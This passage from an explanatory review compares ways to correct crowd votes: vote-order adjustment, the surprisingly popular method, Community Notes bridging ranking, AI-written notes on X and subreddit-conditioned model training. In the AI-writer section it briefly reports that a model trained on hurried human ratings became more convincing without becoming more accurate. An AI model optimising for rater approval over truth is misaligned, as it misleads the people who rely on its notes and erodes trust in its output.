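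Liu and colleagues used the fitted values to compare communities. Sites about mathematics and statistics showed strong herding but little sensitivity to an answer's position. Users of the React and Ask Ubuntu sites responded strongly to highly ranked answers, which the researchers attribute to a need for up-to-date, practical advice. The politics and philosophy sites showed little herding but high sensitivity to position, and the sites where users discuss a community's own rules showed little of either.

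These differences suggest that a single correction for all forums would be wrong, but the herding figures need careful interpretation because they measure the odds that a vote agrees with the majority so far. Mathematicians who independently check a valid proof will also agree with each other, and the measure would count their agreement as herding.

### Asking voters what others will say

CVA can't help when voters honestly believe the wrong answer, but the surprisingly popular method was designed for this problem. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city there, but the capital is Harrisburg.

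The method asks each person for their own answer and for the percentage of other people they think will say yes. It then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. In the Philadelphia case, those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no often know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict more yes votes than there are, so the method selects no.

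Prelec and colleagues describe an idealised version in which 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real. To complete the example, suppose that people start out thinking the two cases equally likely:

1. Someone who leans towards yes takes this as evidence that Philadelphia is the capital, and now thinks so with a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. They predict 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes votes.
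2. Someone who leans towards no thinks it is the capital with a probability of only 20%, and predicts 66% yes votes.
3. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% of people vote yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.
4. Yes received 60% of the votes against a prediction of 73%, and no received 40% against 27%. The surprisingly popular answer is no, which is correct.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideally rational voters. Their method always selects the answer best supported by the voters' evidence if there are many voters and all of them are ideally rational.

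"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" (2017) tested a method that chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted it would. The test used 490 items of four kinds: state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

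The artworks show how a majority can be less accurate than its members. Most art is cheap, so professionals who don't recognise a piece sensibly guess a low price. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all relied on the same general knowledge about prices, and the vote counted that knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

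Later tests on predictions of future events were less encouraging. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies.

| Events predicted | Voters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 American football games | Students with the best knowledge scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
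| 110 US election races in 2018 | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races in 2018 | Workers with the best knowledge scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 US election races in 2018 | Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of basketball and betting forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the method works best with people who know the subject. The table is consistent with this, but the gains are one to seven extra correct predictions, too few to rule out chance. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat both methods in all three studies. An earlier football test, published by Lee, Danileiko and Vi in 2018, found the method worse than a majority vote. However, their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* later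 corrected a coding error in the results for self-rated experts.

Predicting future events may be an unfair test of the method, because there may be no informed minority for it to find. Some people know the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows who will win next week's game. Technical questions are more like the Philadelphia case. Suppose most readers upvote a Python answer that converts a list to a set, because it passes a quick test. The few who know that this loses the list's order probably also know that others will miss it. If people predict that 15% will reject the answer and 30% do, the method rejects it.

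A forum could not apply the method to its existing votes, because it has never asked voters for the predictions. It would also have to hide the scores, or voters would base their predictions on them. On Arena, each pair of answers usually has one voter, so there is no share of votes to compare with a prediction. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single answers to ranked lists, which would suit a forum better. Voters could still cheat by predicting low support for an answer they want to win, though Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

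The method may be less useful when the voters are AI models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested a version that estimates the predictions from how often models' answers agree, and found it no better than a majority vote. The paper's explanation is that strong models have fewer of the systematic biases that the method exploits in people. Another possible reason is that all the models can make the same mistake, as Kohli's panel sometimes did, and no way of counting votes can select the correct answer if no model gave it.

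### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections and context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or not, and the public sees only the notes that score well enough. When the feature began in 2021 as Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A politically one-sided group of raters could meet that threshold on its own.

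Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which is the best-known example of bridging-based ranking. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general baseline and i_u is the rater's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and a rater tends to like notes from the same side of the scale. The score i_n determines whether the public sees the note. It is the helpfulness left over once the baseline, the rater's leniency and the match in viewpoints have explained as much as they can.

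The algorithm infers the viewpoint scale from who agrees with whom across thousands of notes. It uses no labels for who is liberal or conservative, yet the scale lines up closely with politics. The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values, and the penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and gives a note a high score only when people with different viewpoints find it helpful. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

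For a small example, suppose raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1. All of them are equally lenient, and the baseline μ is 0.3. Ten people rate each note. With the published penalties and the viewpoints of the raters held fixed, the scores are:

| Note | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Share of all ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.20 |
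| Broadly liked | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.49 |
| Unanimous | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.69 |

The one-sided note would have passed the old 84% rule, and the broadly liked one would have failed it. The new rule reverses both decisions. Each score is close to the average of the two camps' helpful rates minus the baseline, so the size of a camp hardly matters. This protects the minority, but it also means that a single rater decided the result for the one-sided note.

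A note that everyone approves gets the highest score whether it is true or false. If both camps share a misconception, their votes contain no disagreement for the algorithm to use. The algorithm measures approval that doesn't depend on viewpoint, which is related to accuracy only if people's remaining reason to agree is that the note is right.

### Whether the notes are accurate, fast and widespread

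Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by showing Twitter users misleading posts, randomly with or without a note. In a survey of 7,387 users, notes chosen by the algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the algorithm's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points.

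The researchers had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so luck probably inflated the winner's result, as it does the best of several scores on Arena. In a later survey of 15,935 users, with new notes, the reduction was 26%. Both surveys measured whether people stopped believing the post, which a persuasive but false note could also cause.

A 2024 study directly checked the accuracy of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). This is strong evidence for one subject, on which good official sources exist. It doesn't show how many accurate notes failed to get enough support from both sides. Miller and colleagues also cite a study that found reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared.

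Most notes never appear, because establishing agreement across viewpoints takes many ratings. In early 2026, only 9.0% of human-written notes reached helpful status (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*). A note needs about ten ratings in practice, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. By the time enough people have rated a note, the post may already have spread widely.

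Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, trace part of the delay to the algorithm giving careless raters as much weight as careful ones. It adjusts ratings for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then more or less averages them. Their version gives more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings tend to match the final scores of notes. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes.

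"Accuracy" here means closeness to the score a note would get from all its ratings, because the researchers had no independent record of which notes were true. Their method identified bad raters well in artificial data with known quality. But on real notes, someone who is right when most people on both sides are wrong would look like a careless rater and lose influence. The 2022 algorithm carried a similar risk, because it excluded raters who agreed with provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time.

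### AI systems that learn from the ratings

X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them, while people still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training such systems by "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", a name that Tong and colleagues later used for training on citations. The reward would depend on the ratings of the whole community instead of the choices of a few paid labellers. The paper also suggests rewarding notes with a new style or line of research, so that models don't just repeat what has already worked.

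The first AI writer joined in September 2025. A year later, the number of notes reaching the public each day had risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the most productive of these systems, the Community Writer. Ratings guide it at every stage:

1. A small model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of the Grok language model research the post and draft notes. One of them was trained on what raters had found helpful before.
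3. Further models reject drafts that they expect raters to dislike.
4. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached the public, but used only 22% of the ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the system was first 60% of the time. It also extended coverage, as 42% of the posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI writers, and 30% had notes only from people.

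These results are good for speed and efficiency, but every measure of quality comes from ratings, and the system was also trained on ratings. Miller and colleagues did not check whether the notes were true. Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained on hurried human judgements can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Raters on X have safeguards that those evaluators lacked, since notes cite sources and someone from the other side has a motive to find mistakes. Independent fact-checkers would need to test whether these safeguards are enough. The deletion step also gives a lot of power to the first few raters, who may not be typical.

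An outside test supports the claim that raters like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer, submitted 1,614 of its notes over three months, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. But the AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

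To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Timing can therefore still distort a method that corrects for viewpoint, much as it distorts forum votes.

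Combining people and AI has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises based on raters' suggestions. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions up to early May. Revision made the notes more helpful, particularly when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes.

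A shortage of ratings seems to be a large part of the reason. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and each revision counted as a new note that needed new ratings. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. Most of these notes were on posts that had no other note, so the posts may also have been harder to correct.

### Keeping communities apart

Bridging relies on what different groups have in common. For some questions they may have little in common, or users may want an answer suited to their own group. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to give different answers to different Reddit communities, called subreddits. It made a small change to ordinary training by putting the subreddit's name in front of each question, so that the model could learn what each community upvotes instead of an average over all of them.

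The subreddit's name reveals part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call the hidden context behind a vote. In the earlier example, 55% of voters ranked three answers A > B > C and 45% ranked them B > C > A. If the two groups belonged to different subreddits, a model given the name could put A first in one and B first in the other.

Kumar and colleagues collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics and gender. They counted a comment as preferred only if it had at least twice as many upvotes as the other and was posted later, so its lead could not come from having been online longer.

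Knowing the subreddit barely helped a reward model to predict votes. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.2% in politics, and from 66.1% to 66.2% in science. The effect was larger when the researchers trained a policy directly on the pairs. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit concerned:

| Subject | Wins for the model that knew the subreddit, against one that did not | Wins for the same model when given a wrong subreddit, against the right one |
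|---|---|---|
| Finance | 57% | 48% |
| Science | 56% | 44% |
| History | 62% | 44% |
| Politics | 60% | 41% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55% | 46% |

Giving the model the wrong community name made its answers worse, so it had learned something specific to each community rather than just benefiting from having a name in the prompt. People who compared answers for eight subreddits preferred the informed model 46.5% of the time and the other model 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for a conservative subreddit, at 51% to 28%. The human results for history were mixed, although history had shown the largest improvement when GPT-4 judged the answers.

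Both tests compared answers by their likely popularity. Most of the human judges were not regular members of the subreddits, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges flagged about one in seven of the informed version's answers as gibberish.

If a community believes something false, a model trained this way will learn to repeat it to that community. Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers and ignore members who disagree with their community. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so the method treats everyone in a subreddit as if they had the same preferences.

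Separating communities could still help with correctness if a developer chose the right one. The AskHistorians subreddit expects detailed answers with cited sources, so its votes may be a better measure of accuracy than those of a general history forum. The difference in quality between reward models trained on Stack Exchange and on Reddit also suggests that the choice of community matters. But the developer would have to judge which community to trust using something other than the votes.

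### Correctness or fairer approval

All four methods need information that a vote total leaves out:

| Method | Extra information | What it can correct | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Voting Adjustment | The order of the votes, and the answer's position at each one | Some of the effect of position and earlier votes | Voters would probably like the answer under equal conditions |
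| Surprisingly popular | Each voter's prediction of the other votes | A mistaken majority, if some voters know better | The answer has more support than people expected |
| Community Notes | Each rater's history across many notes | The dominance of one viewpoint | People who usually disagree both approve |
| ComPO | The community in which people voted | The averaging of groups with different tastes | This community would probably approve |

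The surprisingly popular method is the only one designed to find the correct answer when most voters are wrong, and the only one tested against known answers on a large scale. It is also the hardest to apply to existing data.

If a popular Stack Overflow answer contained insecure Java code, CVA would remove some of the votes it gained from being listed first, but not those from programmers who tried the code and were satisfied. Community Notes would score the answer highly if programmers of every kind approved of it. It would help only if security specialists had rated enough answers differently from everyone else to be identified as a separate viewpoint, and even then it would treat their objection as one side of a disagreement. ComPO could learn the preferences of a security forum, if someone asked for them. The surprisingly popular method could reject the answer outright, but only if enough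 voters recognised the flaw and expected the others to miss it.
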